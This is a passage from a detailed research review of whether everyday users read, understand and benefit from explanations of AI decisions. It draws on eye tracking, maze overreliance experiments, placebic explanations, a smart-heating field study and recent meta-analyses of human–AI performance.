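Clicks can't measure whether people read an explanation that is always visible, and they can mislead even when people have to open one. The student with the lowest viewing time in the tutoring study looked at the explanations for 0.65 seconds per hint, but a count of clicks would have included that student as a user.

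Viewing time is most informative when it is too short for people to have read the text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 Prolific participants seven charts that explain the output of AI models, once on their own and once with a long text written by a language model. Adding the text raised the median time on a page only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. The text for one chart, a heatmap of a circuit board, was about 200 words long and would take about 50 seconds to read. With the text, the median time on that page fell from 16.0 to 14.8 seconds, including the time people took to enter their ratings, so at least half of the participants can't have read the whole text.

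They still felt that they understood more. People's average rating of how well they understood the model rose by 0.53 points on a five-point scale for the circuit board, the largest gain for any of the seven charts. A few sentences may have been enough to make sense of the heatmap, or people may have felt better informed because a long explanation was there. Either way, if researchers only ask people whether an explanation helped, they can get a positive answer from people who barely read it.

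Truss and colleagues had run nearly the same study with 63 other people in October 2025, using texts from an older language model. In that study, the median time on a page nearly doubled, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. They found no reason for the difference between the two results and warned against generalising from the later one. The warning applies to the drop-out experiment too. Two groups from the same website behaved very differently in almost the same study, so one online experiment is weak evidence of what share of people read explanations.

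Eye tracking avoids some of these problems because it separates time spent looking at the explanation from time spent on the rest of the screen. It also lets researchers compare what people say with where they looked. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen showed an AI's drug recommendation with four explanations beside it. The doctors' opinions of how useful each explanation was were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

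The doctors also looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was dangerous, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations instead of 75, but Nagendran and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance with so few doctors. It is unclear whether people who are suspicious of an AI's advice turn to its explanation or just look more at the advice.

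People may look more at an explanation for reasons other than interest in it. Han and colleagues point out that frequent switching between an AI's answer and an image may reflect careful checking, uncertainty or a demanding interface. People who know a device is recording their eyes may also read more diligently than they would alone. Spillner and colleagues ended their study by asking how to measure attention to explanations without drawing attention to them.

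### Paid participants and people with a stake

People in paid online studies have a reason to hurry, because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay, and some clearly do the minimum. Only 75 of the 128 people in the study by Truss and colleagues passed all of its checks on attention and honesty, although the results for those 75 were much the same. In the drop-out experiment, only 8.7% of participants failed the ordinary attention question, but the AI's choice of students had no effect on their own lives. Ana, the refused loan applicant, has one decision to think about instead of 15, and it concerns her own money. She would probably read 270 words about it, and she might notice that the late payments weren't hers.

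But experiments also encourage reading. Participants have set aside time for a task that includes the explanation, whereas Blendle's users had come to read the news. Someone choosing a video on a phone would presumably spend even less time on an explanation than the people in the drop-out experiment did. The results from paid participants could therefore underestimate how much people like Ana read explanations and overestimate how much most users of a recommender do.

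Hardly anyone in these studies faced real consequences. The nurse planners made plans for a ward of invented nurses, and the doctors treated a mannequin. The tutoring students perhaps came closest to having a stake, since the hints were about their own work, and they spent a lot of time on the explanations. But they were computer-science students reading about an algorithm, so their interest in the subject may have mattered as much as their stake in the result.

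## What decides whether someone looks at an explanation?

Nine in ten Blendle users never opened a reason, while the tutoring students looked at explanations for more than half a minute per hint. Researchers explain such differences in two main ways. One is that people skip explanations out of mental habit. They dislike effort, they stick with the first answer they see, and an explanation can reassure them just by being there. The other is that people weigh the effort of reading against what they expect to gain, perhaps without noticing, and often decide reading isn't worth it.

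The two accounts imply different designs. If people skip explanations out of habit, designers have to interrupt the habit, for example with cognitive forcing. If people are judging whether an explanation is worth the effort, designers can make explanations quicker to use, or save them for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue for the cost-benefit account. In five experiments, 731 people from Prolific had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot study.

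Some participants also got an explanation: the AI's route to the exit, either drawn on the maze or written as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. The first four experiments measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
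|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw the drawn route | 340 | The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not clearly in small or medium ones |
| Drawn or written route | 340 | People overrelied more with the written route, in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the route made a mistake | 286 | Nobody overrelied when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
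| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | People overrelied less with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up to get the explanation | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a drawn route than a written one |

The numbers of people add up to more than 731 because the second and third experiments reused participants from earlier ones.

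The cost-benefit account fits most of these results. In a small maze, finding the exit yourself is about as quick as checking the AI's route, so the explanation saves no effort. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, the explanation saves a lot of effort. The written route contains the same information as the drawn one, but the reader has to match every word to a square. People who got the written route accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the drawn route to help in medium mazes, but it didn't clearly help. They suggest that those mazes may have been too easy.

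The experiments are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence that people choose whether to read an explanation, because the researchers inferred this from people's answers rather than measuring where they looked. Someone who didn't intend to check anything might still notice a blue line running through a wall. The perfect score for that version also comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions.

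The bonus experiment is more convincing on this point because the reward changed while the kind of maze and explanation stayed the same, and a fixed habit shouldn't change with the reward. But under the cost-benefit account, people still dislike effort, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall. Ana's feature importance list would show her what lowered her score, but she couldn't use it to check whether she had a 71% chance of repaying. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar point about SHAP and leave open whether their results would hold for explanations of that kind.

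### When reading pays

An invented example shows how the weighing might work. Suppose that the only reason to read an explanation is to catch a mistake, and that the reader can put the mistake right once she knows about it. Reading then pays if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the explanation reveals it × cost of the mistake > time spent reading

Say the AI is wrong 10% of the time and its explanations reveal half of its mistakes. If a mistake costs two minutes, perhaps because the user starts an article that turns out to be dull, the expected gain from reading is six seconds:

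0.10 × 0.50 × 120 seconds = 6 seconds

If a mistake costs an hour, the expected gain is three minutes:

0.10 × 0.50 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes

The sample text in the drop-out experiment takes a little over a minute to read. At these rates, it would be worth reading only if a mistake lost the reader more than about 22 minutes. The participants' mistakes had no effect on their lives, so skimming was reasonable.

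The same calculation suggests why the size of the maze bonus mattered. In training, the AI was wrong one time in five. If participants expected that to continue, and tracing the route always revealed a mistake, then checking was worth at most a fifth of the bonus, which is 0.2 cents for the smaller bonus and 10 cents for the larger. At the experiments' usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents pays for about 30 seconds, but 0.2 cents pays for only about 0.6 seconds, which is too short for most people to trace a route through a large maze.

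People also have other reasons to read explanations. Some are curious, and a few of the maze participants said they enjoyed the task. Reading a general account of a recommender once may also help someone use it better many times afterwards. But the formula is useful because most things that seem to make people look at explanations change one of its terms.

### Surprise

An unexpected answer makes a mistake seem more likely. If it raises the user's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 10% to 40%, the gain from reading the explanation in the two-minute case rises from 6 seconds to 24.

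What people say is consistent with this. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed thought explanations were most important when the AI's output was unexpected, unfamiliar or disagreeable. In *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023), 32 people without technical training imagined using AI to help them buy a house, ride in a self-driving car, check their risk of diabetes or prepare for an exam, and chose, ranked and commented on different kinds of explanation. They often felt no need for an explanation when they agreed with the AI, but when they disagreed they wanted one so that they could verify its decision, and some would have checked whether it had the right input. Similarly, unexpected ads made people in the advertising diary study more curious.

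The best evidence about what people do comes from a field study, *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). McAreavey, Liu and colleagues installed a smart radiator valve in each of ten English homes for seven weeks and gave the households an app called Squid. The app's AI learned how warm people wanted the room to be at different energy prices and adjusted the heating as the price changed. Eighteen people took part.

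Squid offered several explanations. A log listed every change that the users or the AI had made. A chart showed the temperature the AI would choose at each price, and a gauge showed the AI's estimate of how sensitive the user was to price. A link marked "Want to know more about this profile?" led to four detailed charts of what the AI had learned and how.

People ranked six parts of the app by how much they had used them in the first three weeks, from 6 (most) to 1 (least). Everyone put the main control panel first. The log averaged 2.15 and the detailed charts 1.46, the lowest score. These rankings rely on memory because the researchers had accidentally contaminated the records of page visits.

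The researchers then told participants to watch for cyberattacks and, over the next four weeks, simulated six on each household. In some attacks they fed the AI false temperature choices, and in others they tripled the energy price it used. Every attack made the AI choose a lower temperature. The log became the second most used part of the app, after the control panel.

In several cases the explanations affected what people decided. One participant in the study, Maya, noticed that the heating was set to about 15°C and suspected an attack. The chart showed that the AI had learned to choose 15°C when energy cost about 30p, so she correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. Maya and another participant, Simone, also used the chart to detect attacks on the price. They saw that the AI was responding sensibly to a very high price and worked out that the price itself must be false.

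This is evidence that everyday users can use explanations well, but the conditions encouraged them to try. The researchers had trained each household to diagnose attacks and gave it a £10 voucher for every correct diagnosis. All participants described themselves as confident with technology. Even so, some misread what they saw. One decided there had been an attack because the gauge was in the red, but people's own unusual choices could also cause that. The detailed charts ranked last throughout.

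Surprise also doesn't lead everyone to look at an explanation, because a wrong answer surprises only people who expected a different one. Someone who asks an AI about a subject she knows nothing about has no such expectation, so a plausible mistake gives her no reason to look. The people who depend most on the AI may therefore be the least likely to check it.

### Stakes

The maze bonus shows that people check more when they have more to lose, at least when the sums are small. Similarly, Maya said in the heating study that a fault in a single radiator couldn't do her much harm, and that she would have watched the system more closely if it had controlled every radiator in her home. The tools in Bunt and colleagues' diary study were low-stakes by design, which may be one reason people so rarely wanted explanations.

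People ask for a lot of information when a decision matters. Participants in Jin and colleagues' study wanted to know how the self-driving car had performed in various tests and whether an AI worked equally well for minority groups. They also wanted summaries they could show to other people. Much of this is evidence about how well a system works, which an explanation of one output doesn't provide. Because the study asked people what they wanted and made choosing explanations the task, it doesn't show how many would read them at home.

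In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people with little or no expertise in AI to decide whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. The agency had shelved the real system in 2021 without ever using it live. Participants could pick from 36 explanations in question-and-answer form, covering the data, how the system worked, how staff would use it and the wider context.

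Twelve people worked alone and the rest in eight focus groups. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and to find arguments on both sides. The people working alone read in more depth and did better on the study's tasks, but missed having others to talk to. Individual sessions took about an hour, and group sessions took up to two. So people without training can work through a large set of explanations when they have the time and a decision to make. An agency that held such sessions could get a lot of use out of explanations that hardly any jobseeker would open on their own.

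### Being able to act

If a user can't do anything about the AI's mistakes, she gains nothing from reading an explanation that reveals them, however likely or serious they are. Isaad, one of the heating participants, objected to Squid's price chart for this reason. He called information that didn't lead to any action "pointless", and said the chart didn't tell him to do anything or change his behaviour.

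McAreavey and colleagues found that people used the parts of the app with controls more than the parts that only gave information. The most important controls were also the easiest to find, so the layout may partly explain this. Isaad was also an exception. Most participants seemed satisfied with the chart and seemed to understand that they could retrain or reset the AI if they didn't like what it had learned.

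Two more studies found that people want explanations they can act on. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) showed mock-up explanations to users of a real AI application. Besides deciding when to trust the AI, participants hoped to use the explanations to give it better inputs, get better at the task themselves and send useful feedback to the developers. In Jin and colleagues' study, people who wanted a better result, such as a lower risk of diabetes, looked for factors they could control.

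### Short explanations and good ones

A small experiment suggests that shortening an explanation to reduce the effort of reading it can backfire. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender and gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper.

The researchers separately varied how truthfully an explanation described the system (its soundness) and how much of the system it covered (its completeness). The recommender chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which considered features such as tempo, loudness and energy. The soundest explanation described several of those trees, while the least sound replaced them all with a rule about a single feature. The more complete versions added an overview of the whole process and more detail about listeners with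 similar taste.

People who got the single-feature rule trusted their explanations least. One kept reading that loudness was the reason and couldn't understand why the system never used anything else. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that people can lose trust in oversimplified explanations and may then stop paying attention to them.

More complete explanations, however, seemed more worth the effort. The researchers asked participants whether the time had been worthwhile and whether they would spend as long learning about another recommender, then weighed the answers against their ratings of effort and frustration. The two groups with the most complete explanations gave better scores than the other two. They included the group with the single-feature rule, who found their explanations worthwhile but didn't trust them.

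Each group had only four or five people, so these findings are suggestive at best. The researchers also handed out the explanations and sat with the participants, so the study measured whether people thought the explanations were worth reading after they had read them. Someone deciding whether to click on a link doesn't yet know how good the explanation is.

Still, the music and maze results are compatible. The written route in the maze took more work than the drawn one and gave the reader nothing extra. The fuller music explanations also took more work, but they answered more questions. Cutting an explanation helps when it saves the reader effort without removing the answer. A short text can also be as hard to understand as a long one, and in *"Good" XAI Design*, a study of 87 everyday users, people valued being able to understand the explanation most.

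### Misjudging an explanation, or avoiding it

The cost-benefit account allows for people misjudging what an explanation is worth, since they have to guess before they read it. A recent experiment suggests that they can guess badly. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants assessed a loan applicant whom an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason.

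Participants then learned that the applicant had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which was no cause for concern. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It should have become more valuable, because they now knew that the AI's label was unreliable if it had marked the applicant down for the gap. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher walked them through the reasoning.

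Ana is in the same position, because she knows that the late payments aren't hers and the bank doesn't. Chan's result suggests that people in this situation may overlook the value of an explanation because they think they already know enough. They would be misjudging the benefit of reading it, and making it shorter wouldn't fix that. Telling people what they could do with the explanation might help, for example with a line such as "Check that these payments are yours."

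People may also avoid an explanation because they expect to dislike what it reveals. In Chan's main experiment, participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how it had reached them. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more eager to see the scores but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. When the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared.

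So higher stakes don't always make people look at an explanation. Those participants had money at stake, and an explanation could only make them feel guiltier about choosing the profitable option. But they were playing the role of professionals making a decision about someone else. An everyday user who suspects that an AI has treated her unfairly has an incentive to look.

### Declining an explanation

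If people skip explanations because reading them isn't worth the time, it is hard to call this a failure. In *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people did not readily accept explanations in everyday AI applications. Those who did want explanations wanted ones that fitted their situation and helped them adapt to the system. The researchers argue that designers should respect people's freedom not to use explanations and consider other ways of helping them when an AI's behaviour is unclear.

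Some of the heating participants had a similar view. Kevin said he didn't need to know how the AI worked as long as he was comfortable. Ender compared the AI to a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner can see that it works by looking in the dustbin. Checking the result is often quicker than reading about the process, and for a task like cleaning a floor it is also more reliable.

This defence of not reading is strongest when people know that the explanation exists and will themselves suffer from any mistake. The loan officers in Chan's study also declined explanations, but the borrowers would have suffered from any mistake. Most of the people whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed about ads didn't know there was an explanation, so they couldn't meaningfully decline it. People also can't always judge the result for themselves. They can easily check whether a room is warm, but Ana can't tell from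 a refusal whether the bank made a mistake.

### The few who ask

An explanation that hardly anyone reads can still be worth providing, because one reader's complaint may help many other people. In the invented loan example, 1.2% of refused applicants ended up acting on their explanation. Suppose that a fault in the bank's records wrongly lowers the scores of 100 applicants, and that each has the same 1.2% chance of acting on it independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

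1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the fault affects 300 people, the chance that at least one of them will act on it is about 97%. The other applicants benefit only if the bank investigates the complaint and corrects everyone's records, which it may not do. If the fault affects only Ana, there is a 98.8% chance that nobody will act on it.

The EU's legal rights to an explanation largely work this way. For example, the customer who was refused a phone contract obtained a court ruling that others can now rely on. Such rights are worth having even if most people never use them, as long as people who need an explanation can find out that they have a right to one and get an answer they can use.

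## Do people who read explanations understand the system and decide better?

After reading an explanation, people still have to understand it and act on it. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do next, which is a better test than asking whether they feel they understand. They can test decisions by counting how many people get right with and without an explanation. People often score much worse than their own ratings suggest, although some explanations clearly help.

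### Feeling informed

People tend to think they understand how things like bicycles or tides work until someone asks them to explain. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion in people without technical training.

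Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanations showed feature importance, computed with SHAP. Red cells marked features that raised the risk estimate, blue cells marked features that lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed the exact number of points. Participants could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see what the AI predicted.

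Forty people from a university mailing list did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 people from Prolific did it alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI, but all of the online group had degrees. Participants rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7.

| When they gave the rating | Video call (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
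|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the video-call group, 63% of participants lowered their rating between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, as did 72% of the online group. The online group's final average was lower than its average before seeing any explanations.

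They had reason to. The test had eight multiple-choice questions, such as what risk the AI would give a particular borrower. Random guessing would get 1.86 right on average. The video-call group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so after typically about five minutes of reading, participants got roughly one more answer right than they would have by guessing. Even that gain may not be due to the explanations, because Chromik and colleagues didn't give the test to anyone who had seen only the predictions.

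In the online group, the illusion persisted after people wrote an explanation and took a test, and their ratings barely changed until they saw their scores. People in the video-call group lowered their ratings as soon as they had to put their understanding into words. They had also spent longer on the explanations, averaging 9.8 minutes compared with 3.8 for the online group. Part of the final drop is presumably disappointment at a bad mark on a hard test, which would lower most people's opinion of their knowledge on any subject.

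The test also required more understanding than many everyday users need. People could follow the reasons for one borrower's score, but they struggled to work out from several such cases how the model behaved in general. They remembered rules such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk" and overlooked another feature that mattered in the same cases. Ana, the refused loan applicant, only has to notice the late payments that aren't hers, not predict anyone else's score. The illusion would become a problem for her if she then advised a friend about how the bank decides.

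### Explanations with nothing in them

If an explanation can make people feel informed without teaching them much, it may do so even when it contains no information. An old experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that empty reasons can work in requests between people. When someone asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier with a few pages, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information, 93% agreed. A real reason, being in a rush, raised this only to 94%.

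*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used a mock-up to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

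| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading an empty explanation than after reading a true one, but each group had ten people, so that difference means little. The gap between empty explanations and no explanation is much larger.

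The salad is the most interesting result because it measures a choice instead of an opinion. But a difference of four people against none would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also had some content. The app told users that following its recommendation would get them the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is poor, but the sentence still makes a claim about the salad's quality, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise of the best result instead of the word "since".

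All 30 participants had a background in IT, so none of this is direct evidence about everyday users. Eiband and colleagues reported the figures only descriptively and asked for a larger study. They sensibly suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones, because researchers who compare an explanation only with no explanation can't tell whether its content or merely its presence made the difference.

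Meaningless explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations of its individual answers. People significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. A likely reason for the different result is that people can see when a classifier's reasons don't match the picture in front of them, while a bland sentence about an algorithm gives them nothing to disagree with. Trust doesn't follow how well the system works in either case, so people rely too little on the classifier and too much on the algorithm.

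### The same explanation, different readers

How people interpret an explanation also depends on what they know about AI. Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 American students taking an AI course with 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves and differed only in what appeared beside them.

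The first robot gave reasons in plain language, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second announced its actions, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were the values the software had learned for each possible move, but nobody told the participants what they meant.

The robot that gave reasons was both groups' overall favorite, and its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot. But the people without an AI background favored reasons less strongly than the students did. They ranked the robot that gave reasons as friendlier than the announcing one, but had no clear preference between the two on understandability, confidence that the robot could do the job, or whether it deserved a second chance after failing. For them, a plain status message served much of the purpose that designers expect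 an explanation to serve. Many valued hearing the robot announce a move and then seeing it make that move, which confirmed that nothing was going wrong.

The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the announcing robot, but ranked it as more intelligent. They assumed they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers show only which move the software prefers, not why. People without an AI background also found the numbers hardest to understand, yet they ranked all three robots about equally for intelligence. One person in this group wrote: "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

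Because the robots behaved identically, any difference in how capable they seemed came from the explanations. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict a robot's next move, so it is evidence about people's impressions of the robots, not their understanding. The two groups probably differed in other ways besides their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of online workers. Ana's explanation would label its numbers, which should make them easier to use. But a bank that shows its customers figures to two decimal places may still lead them to trust it more than they should.

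Everyday users do want explanations they can understand, which is what the 87 people in *"Good" XAI Design* valued most. That early-stage study, meant to guide designers, also found that contrastive explanations, which give the reasons for one answer over another, could backfire. That is awkward for the field, because counterfactuals are a close relative and researchers often recommend them for people without technical training. But the study concerns what people value, and the empty explanations show how easily people can feel that they have understood. (The same group's work on people who decline explanations in daily life, described earlier, is a separate study. At least one news account appears to mix up the two.)

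### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation could help people decide better even if they understand the model poorly, and understanding it well may not improve their decisions. Hundreds of experiments have measured decisions made with an AI's help, and two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, cover most of the recent experiments.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). If people working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means people working with the AI average 65.

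People working with an AI did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result. The researchers therefore suggested that their colleagues spend less effort on explanations and more on dividing work sensibly between people and AI.

The same team published a successor in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The overall pattern was the same, but this time people improved more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The team calls this result exploratory. They tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from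 the others in ways that also affect performance.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the experiments in the 2024 analysis and noted which ones gave participants outcome feedback, telling them the right answer after each case. In the studies with explanations, this feedback seemed to make a large difference.

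| Analysis | People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | The better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
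| Berger and colleagues, explanations without feedback | The better of the two alone | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues, explanations with feedback | The better of the two alone | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The table compares people who had an AI with people or AIs working alone, so none of its figures measures the effect of an explanation. Measuring that would require comparing people who got the AI's advice with an explanation to people who got the same advice without one. The analysts then looked at whether the results differed between conditions with and without explanations.

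It is also unclear from the meta-analyses how many participants were everyday users. The studies in the 2024 analysis recruited doctors, students and online workers, among others, and the type of participant made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Online workers are probably the closest of these groups to everyday users, although some of them write software for a living. If so, the average gain of 0.53 is somewhat too high for everyday users.

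### Persuasion can look like help

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without improving their judgement. Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would both be right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the AI would be right on 32, and only the person on 12.

If she follows the AI in half of their disagreements, whoever is right, her score is:

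48 + 16 + 6 = 70

Now add an explanation that is merely persuasive, so that she follows the AI in three quarters of their disagreements:

48 + 24 + 3 = 75

The explanation has raised her score by five points, which would be reported as a success in an experiment. But she now accepts 9 of the AI's 12 avoidable mistakes instead of 6. Following the AI more often can raise her score to 80 at most, which she would reach by copying it every time and contributing nothing herself. To do better than the AI, she has to tell its good advice from its bad. If she followed it in 30 of the 32 cases where it was right and only 5 of the 12 where it was wrong, she would score 48 + 30 + 7 = 85.

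This may be why the 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone but reported no sign that they helped people outperform the AI. It also means that the same persuasive text, such as the one in the drop-out experiment, will look useful in a study with an accurate AI and harmful in a study with a poor one.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this more directly, using a language model to write explanations that were persuasive to different degrees. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with the persuasive ones. This result was exploratory, but it is what one would expect if persuasion makes people give up correct answers.

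Feedback could help people become more selective about when to follow the AI. Someone who learns the right answer after each case can notice that the AI's reasons tend to be thin when it is wrong. That fits the last two rows of the table, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 24 of the 172 effects from conditions with explanations involved feedback, the interval for those 24 includes zero, and no study in the set gave feedback to only some of its participants. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do so.

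If they are right, everyday users are well placed for some decisions and badly placed for others. Someone who watches a film suggested by a recommender knows within minutes whether it is any good. Ana will never find out whether she would have repaid the loan she didn't get, and most people who ask an AI whether a mole looks harmless will wait a long time to learn whether it was right, if they ever do.

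### Where explanations have helped

The best large study of explanations for people without expertise is *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), which used data from 2019. Its 4,302 American participants came from Mechanical Turk. Each read one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear), and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. One group worked unaided, another saw the AI's answer, and a third saw the answer and the words it was based on. For example, the AI labeled a sentence normal because it contained "normal" and "clear".

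For each sentence, the researchers took the majority verdict of three people and compared it with an expert's. The odds of a correct verdict were about 1.5 times as high with the explanation as with the AI's answer alone. The benefit came mostly on sentences that the unaided group got wrong. When the AI was right about these, people who saw only its answer reached the correct verdict 76.4% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people who also saw the explanation. On sentences that the unaided group got right, the explanation made no clear difference.

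Persuasion could account for those figures, since the AI was right in every case they cover. But Genc and colleagues report that explanations also helped when both the unaided group and the AI were wrong, where persuasion alone would have done harm. The explanations in this study were easy to check. If the AI called the sentence about the ear bones abnormal because of the word "erosion", anyone could see that it had missed "no evidence of". The evidence that explanations help when both are wrong is limited, because the unaided group was wrong in only 184 of the 1,048 comparisons, and the AI was also wrong in only some of those.

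The paper has other weaknesses. Each person judged only one sentence, so nobody had a chance to get bored or to learn, and the researchers inferred people's first impressions from other people's answers. According to the abstract, explanations helped more when the AI was confident, but the results table shows a clear benefit only when its confidence was low. Not all participants were everyday users, either. About 18% worked in health care and 19% in IT, though well over 2,500 people worked in neither.

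*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments, and the results suggest when explanations help. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. The re-analysis found that the explanations in this second experiment added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgements already contained. People can usually tell whether a text is positive, so highlighting the cheerful words adds little, but most people don't know which words liars favour. Designers could check this in advance by testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that cover what they miss.

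The participants in both experiments needed to learn something about the case from the explanation. Ana already knows her own case, but she needs to learn what the bank got wrong about it. Experiments with strangers' loans and X-rays can't measure whether an explanation helps her do that, so they may miss the situation where explanations are most useful to everyday users.

Information about when an AI is reliable can also help, even if it gives no reasons for the answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people without an AI helper classified 78.0% of cases correctly. With the AI's decisions alone they got 79.0%, which was not a significant improvement. They did significantly better than people without a helper when they had information about the AI's confidence (82.5%) or an explanation in which the AI assessed itself (81.5%). Adding confidence to the decision produced a modest gain of between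 one and two correct answers per person. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the groups, whereas the lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues felt that they understood more but did badly on the test.

Explanations have helped experts too. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two preregistered experiments in which people inspected images from their own field of work. They performed better when a heatmap marked the areas behind the AI's prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. But experts can look at a marked area and recognise that nothing is wrong with it, while everyday users can do this only when the explanation points to something they can judge for themselves, such as the words in the radiology reports or the walls of the maze.

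### "Everyday users do not engage with Explainable AI"

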